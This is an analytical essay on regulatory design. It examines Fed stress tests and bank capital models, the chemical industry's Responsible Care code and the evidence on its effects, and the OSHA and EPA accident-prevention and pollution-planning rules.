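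In the safest-looking German group, the models produced 1.9 of capital per 100 of unsecured lending, while actual defaults implied 6.1. The floor is 72.5 percent of the standard charge of 8, or 5.8, so it would close most of the gap if it applied to each group separately. But it applies to the bank as a whole, so a bank can offset low figures on these loans with high figures on its weaker borrowers. Where the floor does bind, the bank again faces something like a flat charge on its next loan, which gives it an incentive to choose a riskier borrower.

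The EU is phasing in the floor, which is 50 percent for 2025 and 55 percent for 2026 and will reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, US law has not let models push a large bank's requirement below the standard one. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made three new proposals on bank capital. Barr (2026), a member of the Fed's board, wrote in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* that he supported many of the individual provisions but could not support any of the three proposals. He objected that the package, combined with changes the Fed was making to its stress tests, would lower capital requirements.

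### When the supervisor owns the model

One remedy is to have supervisors build the models, but Behn and colleagues doubt that this would work because banks would still adapt their behaviour to whatever model the supervisor used. US stress tests are the closest thing to a trial of this remedy.

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in an imagined recession. The Fed writes a scenario that includes conditions such as how far house prices fall and how high unemployment rises, then uses models to estimate each bank's losses on its loans and trading positions. The banks supply detailed data, but the Fed's own models produce most of the loss figures.

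The first US test, in 2009, covered 19 large banks at a time when investors didn't trust their accounts. Supervisors told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion, and nine raised their share from private investors within six months. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, credits the tests with helping to lift large banks' core capital ratios from about 5 percent to 12 percent or more since then. Basel III also raised capital requirements over those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the tests.

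Since 2020, stress test results have directly affected each bank's capital requirement through the stress capital buffer. If a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12 to 9 percent in the test scenario and it plans to pay dividends worth half a point over a year, it must hold a buffer of 3.5 points above the minimum. The lowest possible buffer is 2.5 points. A bank can therefore lower its requirement by becoming safer or by only looking safer in that scenario.

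Some banks took the second course in the late 2010s by buying "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and according to Barr they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn they would soon have expired, and renewing them would have been prohibitively expensive. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

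### Should banks see the test in advance?

The Fed has long published its scenarios and a description of its models, and its *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019) added more detail. Banks wanted the models themselves. In December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should publish drafts of both the models and the scenarios for comment, as it would for other rules.

They have a point, because the buffer binds a bank as firmly as any other requirement, and a bank that can't see the model can't show that it is wrong. An error may also harm the public, and outside researchers can't find it if the model is secret. When the Fed put off new buffers in February 2026, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said public feedback would let it "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models", according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer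 for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Secrecy also did not prevent the macro hedges, because the banks needed only the published scenario to construct them.

Barr has made the fullest case against the changes. He is not neutral, since he worked on the first test at the Treasury and has voted against the changes throughout, but the mechanisms he describes are specific. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he argues that a bank with the full model can compare it with its own estimates, find the assets whose risk the Fed understates, and buy more of them. If every large bank does this, they will all hold the same assets and lose money together if the model is wrong about them. He adds that comments will push requirements down, because banks will object to whatever raises them and keep quiet about whatever lowers them.

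Barr also expects banks to cut the margin they hold above their requirements once the test becomes routine, and to spend less on their own risk management because managing to the Fed's model will be enough. He calls the result a "model monoculture".

Evidence from earlier years makes the first of these plausible. Banks complained that the old, less predictable test led them to hold more capital and pay out less. If they held the extra as insurance against a surprise, they will hold less under a predictable test and so have less capital when a real recession comes. The prediction about risk management is harder to judge, because nobody publishes figures on what banks spend on it beyond what the test requires. Barr complains that the Fed accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

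In October 2025 the Fed nevertheless proposed to publish its models, with changes, and to invite comments on the scenarios every year. Barr calculated that the new models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed said changes to its model of bank revenue would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on the industry's own estimates of some income and costs, and banks would have reason to make those estimates more optimistic. If he is right, the Fed's model will bring back part of the Basel II problem.

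In February 2026 the Fed froze the banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models the public had commented on. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saying that the comment process was already making the tests stagnate. Because of the freeze, the June 2026 test did not change any bank's buffer. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the largest banks' combined capital fell less in that test than in any other since 2020.

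The board approved the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will take comments each year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models, and from 2028 it will set each bank's buffer from the average of its last two results. It expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. After this year's test, the banks paid out more to shareholders than in 2019, the previous record year, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It is too early to know whether banks will use the published models as Barr fears.

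Barr proposes to stop using the test to set capital. An ordinary rule would fix the buffers, at a level high enough to make up for the change, and the Fed would keep running the tests to find weak spots. Banks would then gain little from making themselves look safer for the test, and the Fed would no longer have a legal reason to publish its models. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants the tests to become a flexible supervisory tool. Barr admits that the requirement would be cruder, since most banks would get a standard buffer and a bank with unusual risks would hold more only if the Fed singled it out.

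## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's own code, before and after outside audits

Supervisors can order a bank that understates its risks to hold more capital, but no government enforced the code on safety, health and the environment that the US chemical industry wrote for itself in the late 1980s. The code, called Responsible Care, applied to every member of the main trade association, so each member knew that its largest rivals had made the same promise. If firms hold back on safety mainly because they fear being the only one to pay for it, that shared promise should have made them more willing to spend.

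The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care code in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The industry's reputation had worsened throughout the 1980s, in large part because of the Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

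The code had ten guiding principles and six sets of management practices, more than 100 practices in all. The practices covered what a firm should have in place, such as a plan for transport accidents, and each firm set its own targets. The pollution section required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but no particular amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

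Each firm graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, there was no deadline at first, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how any single firm was doing. The association could expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox studied it. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on each other.

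Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized member companies. At some, managers said the code did little beyond making them write down what they already did, which is close to symbolic compliance. At others, senior managers put significant resources into it. All 16 had begun to audit the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. Nash concludes that the code changed how firms dealt with outsiders more than how they ran their plants.

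Even the plants' openness with outsiders was limited. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that campaigners phoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered all nine.

### Dirtier members, slower improvement

Nobody has published what members spent on the code, so researchers have judged it by emissions and accidents. King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic chemical releases that US factories above a certain size must report each year. Firms report their own releases, but the law requires this of members and non-members alike. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about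 a third of the plants.

Plants differ in size, products and the toxicity of their releases, so comparing raw totals would be misleading. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the quantity at which an accidental spill requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each branch of the industry in each year. A plant's relative emissions are the gap between its actual and expected releases, divided by the typical size of such gaps.

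Suppose resin plants with 200 workers normally release 10 units and typically differ from that by 4. A resin plant of that size that releases 14 units scores +1, and one that releases 6 scores −1. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Firms that scored as dirtier than others of their size and type were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. So were large firms, firms with well-known names, and firms in the more polluting branches of the industry.

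From 1990 to 1996, members' scores also improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 a year. The gap is small, about a ninth of the usual variation in firms' yearly improvement, but statistically significant. King and Lenox controlled for size, visibility and the starting level of pollution, though members may have differed in other lasting ways. When they compared each firm with itself over time, which removes all fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer significant. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the code slowed members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

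Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubt that either of King and Lenox's results is conclusive. Firms chose whether to belong, which could bias the main estimate in either direction. The comparison of each firm with itself relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox also had to estimate plant size in most years from figures on changes in production, which plants reported badly. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

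King and Lenox's before-and-after comparison comes closer to measuring the code's own effect. Because the association existed before the code, they could compare how members and non-members changed once it began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, and members' by only about 2. Counted by plant instead of by firm, the increases were 13 and 6 points. The difference remained significant after they controlled for fixed differences between firms.

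King and Lenox suggest that the code may have done more to improve non-members than members, by drawing activists' and neighbours' attention to firms outside it. If so, a voluntary code can raise effort among firms that never signed it. But that attention may have come from the inventory, which had only recently made every plant's releases public. Members, being larger and better known, were probably under scrutiny already. They may also have reported more carefully, King and Lenox note, and so looked dirtier in 1990 than they were. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving too.

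### The smoke screen

King and Lenox argue that a shared code can serve as a smoke screen. If each firm responded to public pressure in its own way, outsiders could tell from the response how serious the firm was, but they can't once every firm makes the same commitments. A firm with a poor record then gains the most from belonging, and after an accident it can argue that it was following accepted practice. A shared certificate had a similar effect on firms A and B in the opening example, where it wiped out the careful firm's premium.

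The screen works only while outsiders can't judge firms' performance themselves. The inventory was public, but King and Lenox needed toxicity weights, a commercial database of employee numbers and a separate estimate for each branch of the industry before they could compare firms fairly. A neighbour or a local reporter would not do that work, and in many industries no such data exist.

The membership figures are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. Many members presumably joined the association before it had a code, so they can't have joined to hide behind the code. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left to protect their reputations.

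There is better evidence that the code protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical firm's accident did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had formed a body to regulate itself. Members could get this benefit without running cleaner plants. Unlike fishermen, who soon have fewer fish if they cheat on a catch limit, chemical firms that pollute suffer mainly when the public notices.

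Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using a longer period and a different method. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and predicted whether a firm would join partly from the circumstances of its other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it wouldn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method fails if cleaner technology spreads between a firm's plants, though their tests found no sign of this.

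Member plants' toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9 percent higher than that of equivalent non-member plants, a gap equal to about four years of the industry's average progress. In an earlier working paper with a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no change on average and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in some versions of the model. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but the code did not reduce pollution on average in either paper.

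### Fewer accidents, at least early on

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached the opposite conclusion about accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They studied 2,963 plants over the same years, counting accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three. They estimated that the code prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69 percent.

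Member plants had a higher raw accident rate than non-member plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The 69 percent fall depends on Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the code, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. Members tended to be larger firms in dirtier branches, which could explain some of that gap, but the full gap is a large assumption. When they matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

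Still, the code could plausibly have improved safety without reducing pollution. Preventing accidents saves a firm money on liability and insurance, and it depends largely on managers paying attention, which the code encouraged by making chief executives sign reports and face their peers at regular meetings. Cutting toxic releases usually means buying equipment, and the law left several of the chemicals in the inventory unregulated. The code may have led firms to act in their own interests but not to bear costs for the benefit of others.

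Any benefit from membership did not last. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that only the early members gained, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had predicted membership from the share of a firm's emissions that fell under strict federal air rules, reasoning that a firm already obliged to cut those emissions could join at little extra cost. That share did not predict membership in the later data, which weakens the case for their method.

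### Outside audits from 2005

By 2002 the code had lost much of its purpose, because government accident and pollution rules required most of what had once gone beyond the law. These rules covered 75 percent of the code's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to figures from a trade magazine cited by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Some companies had begun to distance themselves from the code.

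The association responded by requiring members to obtain certification from an independent, accredited auditing firm between 2005 and the end of 2007 and to renew it every three years. Auditors visited each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. This was stricter than the earlier reviews, which were optional and carried out by teams made up largely of industry managers. Only about half of members had gone through one by 2000. But the new auditors still certified that a firm had a system for setting and pursuing goals, and did not require any particular level of emissions or accidents.

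Li and colleagues compared accidents at 1,460 plants, 445 of them owned by members, before and after outside audits began. Certification had no statistically significant effect. The estimate was a rise of 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a margin of error of about half an accident either way. Members averaged only 0.81, so the data can't rule out that certification halved the rate. The whole sample had only 150 accidents this serious in 16 years, so even a useful reform would be hard to detect. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), used 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

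For pollution, Vidovic and colleagues at first reported a success. In a draft from May 2013 they found that certified plants had cut their releases to the air by significantly more than other plants. The averages explain why that was less impressive than it sounds:

| | Average releases before 2005 (pounds) | Average releases from 2005 (pounds) | Fall in pounds | Approximate fall at a typical plant |
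|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 150,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 28% |
| Non-members | 64,000 | 48,000 | 16,000 | 26% |

Member plants polluted much more than non-member plants to begin with, so a similar percentage cut removed far more pounds of pollution. When Vidovic and colleagues measured proportional change instead of pounds, certification had no significant effect.

The result in pounds then weakened as well. For a December draft, Vidovic and colleagues dropped plants that had moved between member and non-member firms and kept only firms with several plants, which left 935 plants instead of 4,169. The effect was significant only at the 10 percent level, and it disappeared when they allowed it to vary from year to year. In the published paper, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2019) found no statistically significant effect at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li and colleagues had relied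 on the early draft when they concluded in 2014 that outside audits could make a code work where it was failing. Evidence from this programme no longer supports that conclusion.

None of these studies had membership lists for 2002 to 2004. Li and colleagues report that the association refused to supply them despite repeated calls and emails. They assumed that firms listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout.

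King was more hopeful about the reform. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King credits the industry with responding to the 2000 study by changing the programme's leadership, adding outside checks and designing a way to discipline firms. King also says that later research seemed to show a positive effect. That research found members had become more likely to adopt environmental management systems that reduce toxic waste, but it predates the first round of mandatory audits, so it can't show what the audits achieved.

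### Did membership buy lighter inspection?

Firms may also have joined hoping for lighter inspection, as some did with the 33/50 programme. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Member plants received fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are the best test of favourable treatment because OSHA doesn't schedule them in response to a plant's current performance. The drop was too small to lower a member's overall chance of being inspected.

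In Li and colleagues' data for 1995 to 2010, Responsible Care members had slightly more accidents per plant than non-members, though the difference was not statistically significant. A regulator with few inspectors has good reason to send them to other plants if members are safer, but membership was a weak sign of safety if OSHA was relying on it.

This would matter more if inspections prevent accidents. Li and colleagues found fewer accidents at plants that had been inspected more often two to five years earlier. Some of that difference is probably chance, because accidents trigger inspections and a plant that has just had a rare accident usually returns to its normal rate. Still, a code that leads a regulator to inspect less has to prevent some accidents itself to keep workers as safe as before.

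### Codes with a penalty behind them

Other industries have enforced their codes more strictly. The chemical distributors' association adopted a code in 1991 and later made outside verification compulsory. It ended three memberships in 1995 and nine more when firms refused an on-site review. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept verification, because the manufacturers who supplied them already audited them and could take their business elsewhere. In 2002, Nash called for research on whether the stricter code had produced better environmental results.

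The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US utilities founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. King and Lenox, drawing on the work of the political scientist Joseph Rees, attribute much of its success to backing from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission could then make its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. By contrast, a chemical firm that ignored Responsible Care risked, at worst, losing its trade association membership.

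The nuclear industry also had advantages that a regulator can't easily create in other industries. It had far fewer companies, so they could watch each other more easily. Government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent heavily on safety had little reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival.

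## Mandatory accident prevention and pollution planning at US plants

While the chemical industry's trade association was writing Responsible Care, Congress was working on a compulsory counterpart. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. The next year Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require accident-prevention rules from OSHA, to protect workers, and from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to protect the public and the environment outside the plant.

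Both agencies wrote management-based rules, which require a firm to analyse its own risks and write and follow a plan, but do not set the results it must achieve. Older environmental rules mostly prescribe equipment, such as a filter, or limit how much pollution a plant releases. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, argue that planning suits hazards that differ from site to site. University and company laboratories, for example, produce a changing mixture of chemical wastes. A regulator would need a vast amount of detail to write a standard for each laboratory, but the people who run it already have that detail. Recent laws on the most advanced AI models take the same approach, for much the same reason. However, it is far easier for an inspector to check that a plan exists than to judge whether it is any good.

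### What a covered plant has to do

OSHA's Process Safety Management standard, issued in 1992, applies to plants that hold more than a set amount of a listed hazardous chemical. A plant must analyse what could go wrong in each process, train its workers, maintain its equipment, and review any change to a process before making it. It must also issue permits for welding and other hot work. It must investigate accidents, but the standard does not require it to report them to OSHA.

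The EPA's Risk Management Program, issued in 1996, added duties to people outside the fence. A covered plant must:

- estimate who would be in danger from a worst-case release and from a likelier one;
- run an accident-prevention programme based on the OSHA standard;
- prepare for emergencies together with local responders;
- keep a five-year history of its accidents;
- send the EPA a summary, called a risk management plan, at least every five years.

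The duties are lighter for simple processes. They are lightest where no recent accident has had effects outside the plant and a worst-case accident would not reach a school, hospital or other public place. The rule does not limit how many accidents a plant may have.

### Fewer reported accidents, and no comparison group

The accident histories gave researchers data that OSHA's standard had not. In *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, a joint project of the EPA and the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) compared the first two rounds of filings. The number of plants filing fell from 15,145 in 1999–2000 to 12,065 in 2004–05.

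Many of the plants missing from the filings had cut their stocks of a listed chemical to below the threshold or switched to something safer. Some water works replaced chlorine gas with other disinfectants. The rule did not require these changes, so they look like crowding in, although the plants made them largely to escape the rule. The gain in safety is uncertain because some plants that should have filed may not have, and plants differed in how they calculated the quantity on site. A plant that stores less may also need more deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto the road.

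Another 10,446 plants filed both times, and they reported accidents significantly less often in the second round, even though they held more hazardous chemicals relative to the thresholds. But nearly all of the fall was in accidents that injured employees or contractors. Accidents with effects outside the plant were as frequent as before, and accidents overall were no less severe.

A rule that made releases rarer should have reduced both kinds of accident. Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference. Plants may have moved control rooms and staff away from the dangerous equipment, which protects workers but does not prevent leaks. Or plants may have become stricter about what they counted as a reportable injury. The threshold was one employee needing medical treatment, which left room for judgement. Kleindorfer and colleagues concluded that changed reporting could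 account for some or all of the fall, and that the EPA's original estimate of the rule's benefits had been very optimistic.

Even accurate reports would not show that the rule caused the fall in accidents. The first round of histories went back to June 1994, before the rule existed, so they roughly compare accidents before and after it. Plants outside the rule don't file accident histories, so there is no comparison group for estimating how much accidents would have fallen anyway because of newer equipment or a general decline in workplace injuries. Many covered plants had also been following the OSHA standard since 1992, so they were already regulated in the "before" period.

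Another problem is that the sample of 10,446 plants would exclude any that closed after a disaster or got rid of their most dangerous chemical. A few very large accidents also dominate the averages. The EPA's summary of *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* calls this the "Texas City effect", after the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery there. Ten years without such an explosion would be weak evidence that the next one had become less likely.

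### Plans that nobody had to follow

State pollution laws offer a better test, because some states had them and others did not. Massachusetts passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989, after residents of Woburn blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia. Environmental campaigners seemed likely to win a ban on many toxic chemicals, so industry negotiated this milder law to prevent it. Firms had to track how they used toxic chemicals, write a plan for using less, and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but they did not have to carry it out.

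Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 states that adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, she compared changes at plants under these rules with changes at plants elsewhere.

Plants that had to plan cut their total toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating or recycling it afterwards. The laws typically required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out, so these cuts went beyond what the law required. Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to crowding in.

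The finding on source reduction is important because programmes that reward results can have the opposite effect. In *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, McGuire, Hoang and Prakash found that the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme encouraged both treatment and prevention, and that the gains in treatment outlasted the programme. But they warn that a programme focused on outcomes can lead firms to favour treatment at the expense of prevention. A firm that has to trace each chemical through the plant is more likely to notice one it could do without than a firm that only has to meet a target, which it can do by adding a filter.

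Bui (2010), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, examined a broader set of state pollution-prevention programmes at 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003. Average releases were 39 percent lower after a state adopted a programme than before. After Bui accounted for differences between plants, industries and years, adoption was associated with a decline of only 11.5 to 12.4 percent, less than a third of the simple before-and-after difference.

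Bui's results also give some reason to doubt that state laws alone explain the cuts. Free technical help and education worked best, and states often combined several measures, so some of the effect Bennear found may come from the help rather than the duty to plan. The effect was larger in states that adopted programmes early (24 percent) than in later ones (5 percent), perhaps because plants in the late states had already picked up the same ideas from elsewhere.

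Both studies rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, whose self-reported figures regulators generally can't verify. Bui found that penalties for failing to report lowered reported releases only for substances that regulators could easily monitor. Filing fees were associated with higher reported releases, which probably reflects a change in reporting. A plant that has written a plan to use less of a chemical might also measure its releases more carefully, or find a calculation method that gives a lower figure.

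Whether the cuts lasted is as important as their size. Plants should find the cheapest savings in their first plan, such as fixing a leaking valve or cutting an unnecessary rinse, and will find less in later plans. If planning helps mainly by uncovering these savings, releases should drop for a few years and then follow the same trend as elsewhere, at a lower level. A lasting difference in the rate of improvement would be stronger evidence that the law had changed how much firms were willing to spend.

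Other evidence fits the discovery explanation. Coglianese and Nash write that when the first inventory reports came out in the late 1980s, some managers were shocked to find their companies near the top of the EPA's list of polluters, and began setting goals and training staff. These managers had not known how much they were releasing, rather than waiting for their competitors to act.

A level playing field does not easily explain Bennear's result, because factories in states with planning laws cut their releases by more even though they competed with factories in states without such laws. Firms may instead have acted to prevent stricter laws, as in the theory of Maxwell and colleagues. Massachusetts firms had just seen how close a ban could come. If that was their motive, the planning law raised voluntary effort partly because stricter laws might have followed, and the effort could fade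 along with the threat.

### Inspectors, penalties and voluntary systems

A planning rule depends on someone checking that firms follow their plans. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to go where there has just been an accident or a complaint, and injuries there would often have fallen anyway.

California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent.

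Both groups were under the same safety laws throughout, yet inspections still reduced injuries. The uniform mandate alone had therefore left a substantial number of preventable injuries. The study doesn't show whether firms fixed only the faults inspectors cited or also made other improvements, so it is evidence about actual safety but not about over-compliance.

Inspections did not appear to harm the firms. Levine (2012) told Congress that the research found no reduction in sales, credit ratings, employment or wages, and that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. Savings on compensation don't show what the safety improvements cost, but the lack of detectable harm suggests that firms could afford them. This weakens the claim that competition kept these firms from improving safety, because a firm that saves money by preventing injuries has no need to wait for its rivals to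 do the same.

Other research also finds that actual enforcement reduces injuries more than the general risk of an inspection does. ISHN's *Study: OSHA citations, penalties reduce workplace injuries* (2015), a trade magazine's account of work by a health and safety research institute, reports strong evidence that citations and fines reduce injuries at the firms that receive them.

But firms may respond narrowly. Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, followed 2,965 listed US manufacturers with 4,474 OSHA violations in total. Firms with more past violations were less likely to break the same clause again, but more likely to break other clauses, and their total number of violations was higher. Managers may be shifting attention to whatever the inspector wrote down, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. Firms with many past violations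 may also be more dangerous, or inspectors may look harder at them. The study is a regression on firms' records, without random assignment, so it can't fully separate these explanations.

Fan and colleagues also found that enforcement worked significantly better when penalties were stringent and when the firm was certified under OHSAS 18001, a voluntary international standard for managing workplace safety. Required and voluntary efforts therefore seem to reinforce each other here. A working safety system lets a firm trace a citation back to its cause, where it might otherwise repair only the cited guard rail. However, firms that choose certification may have had more committed managers to begin with. Third-party certification under Responsible Care, which was mandatory for members, had no detectable effect on accidents.

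### A rule rewritten with each administration

The EPA's accident rule was fairly stable for two decades. Since 2017 the agency has changed it twice in one direction and once in the other, and it is now working on another reversal, under rulemaking number 2050-AH37. A law-firm commentary, JD Supra's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, calls this "regulatory oscillation across administrations". The changes to two of the most disputed provisions show the pattern:

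| | Study of safer technology | Third-party audits |
|---|---|---|
| **2017** | Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills must study alternatives and whether they are practicable | Added |
| **2019** | Dropped | Dropped |
| **2024** | Refineries and chemical plants must study alternatives, and some must adopt at least one measure | After one accident |
| **2026 (proposed)** | Only new processes need a study, and nobody has to adopt anything | After two accidents in five years, or not at all |

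The 2024 version went beyond planning and required some plants to adopt a safety measure. These were plants with a recent accident, plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, and refineries using hydrofluoric acid, which is extremely toxic. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023), a draft prepared for that rule, estimated that it would cost 11,740 plants a total of $256.9 million a year, including $168.7 million for adopting the measures. The rule also gave operators the authority to shut down a process they thought might cause a catastrophic release.

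In its 2026 notice proposing the rollback, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, the EPA argues that the adoption requirement would have to prevent at least 60 percent of accident costs at the affected plants to pay for itself, or at least 75 percent if the cost of the studies is included. The calculation leaves out harms that the agency did not express in money, but the EPA says it knows of no data suggesting the rule would meet this demanding target.

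The agency's evidence that existing plans are already working is weaker. It infers that most of the 662 affected plants are managing their risks well because 72 percent had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023. The plants had 184 accidents in that period, an average of 0.28 each. If all of them had been equally dangerous, about 76 percent would have had no accident by chance alone. Five years without an accident is therefore poor evidence of good management, just as bank supervisors could learn little about a risk model from a year without defaults.

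The EPA also notes that six of the 43 refineries using hydrofluoric acid accounted for 89 percent of the group's accident costs, and it takes this as a reason to pursue individual plants through enforcement. The argument has some merit, since a past accident is one of the best predictors of another. But when a few large explosions make up most of the total, costs will always look concentrated afterward, and regulators could not have used that concentration to decide beforehand which six refineries to fine.

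The EPA reports that accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Its notice gives these figures both for all registered plants and for those under the programme's strictest tier, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, correctly objects in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that the figures predate the main provisions of the 2024 rule. They therefore can't show that those provisions failed, though accidents did fall without them.

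By contrast, *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases from industrial accidents that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years. This rise and the EPA's trend could both be real, because the EPA's figure covers only accidents that registered plants reported from covered processes.

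The EPA has compared states to see whether safer-technology studies prevent accidents, but the comparison did not settle the question. In 2019 it found that accident rates were no lower in places that already required something similar, and used this to justify dropping its own requirement. Its 2022 review was more convincing. It reexamined New Jersey, the main example, and concluded that the state had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion.

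### Whether a plan should bind the firm that writes it

The EPA now says that requiring a practicability study without a duty to act on it would burden firms with paperwork and probably not improve safety. Bennear's results suggest otherwise, at least for pollution, since firms that only had to write plans went on to cut their releases. Accident prevention may differ, however, because using less solvent saves a firm money every month, while preventing an explosion saves money only if one would otherwise have happened. Managers therefore have less reason to act on what a safety study finds.

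A related argument against making plans binding is that if a refinery must install whatever it finds to be practicable, its engineers have a reason to find very little practicable. The EPA raises this possibility for the replacement of hydrofluoric acid, a change that can cost as much as $900 million. Massachusetts avoided the problem by letting firms write ambitious plans at no risk, but this also meant that firms could leave those plans unimplemented.

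Nobody seems to have measured how the repeated rewriting has affected investment in plant safety. The EPA does not know how much firms have spent on the 2024 rule and has asked them in its notice. Most of that rule's new duties would apply from May 2027. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, still described the rollback as a proposal in August 2026.

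In theory, doubt about whether a rule will last should delay spending. Suppose a safety measure costs 10, the deadline is a year away, and managers think there is an even chance that the rule will be repealed before then. Buying now costs 10, while waiting costs 5 on average, or 7 if a last-minute purchase costs 14. A firm that wanted the measure for its own reasons would buy it anyway, but a firm that was willing to pay only if its rivals had to would wait. If the rule is then repealed, any firm that bought early has paid for something its rivals never have to buy, which gives it a good reason to wait next time.

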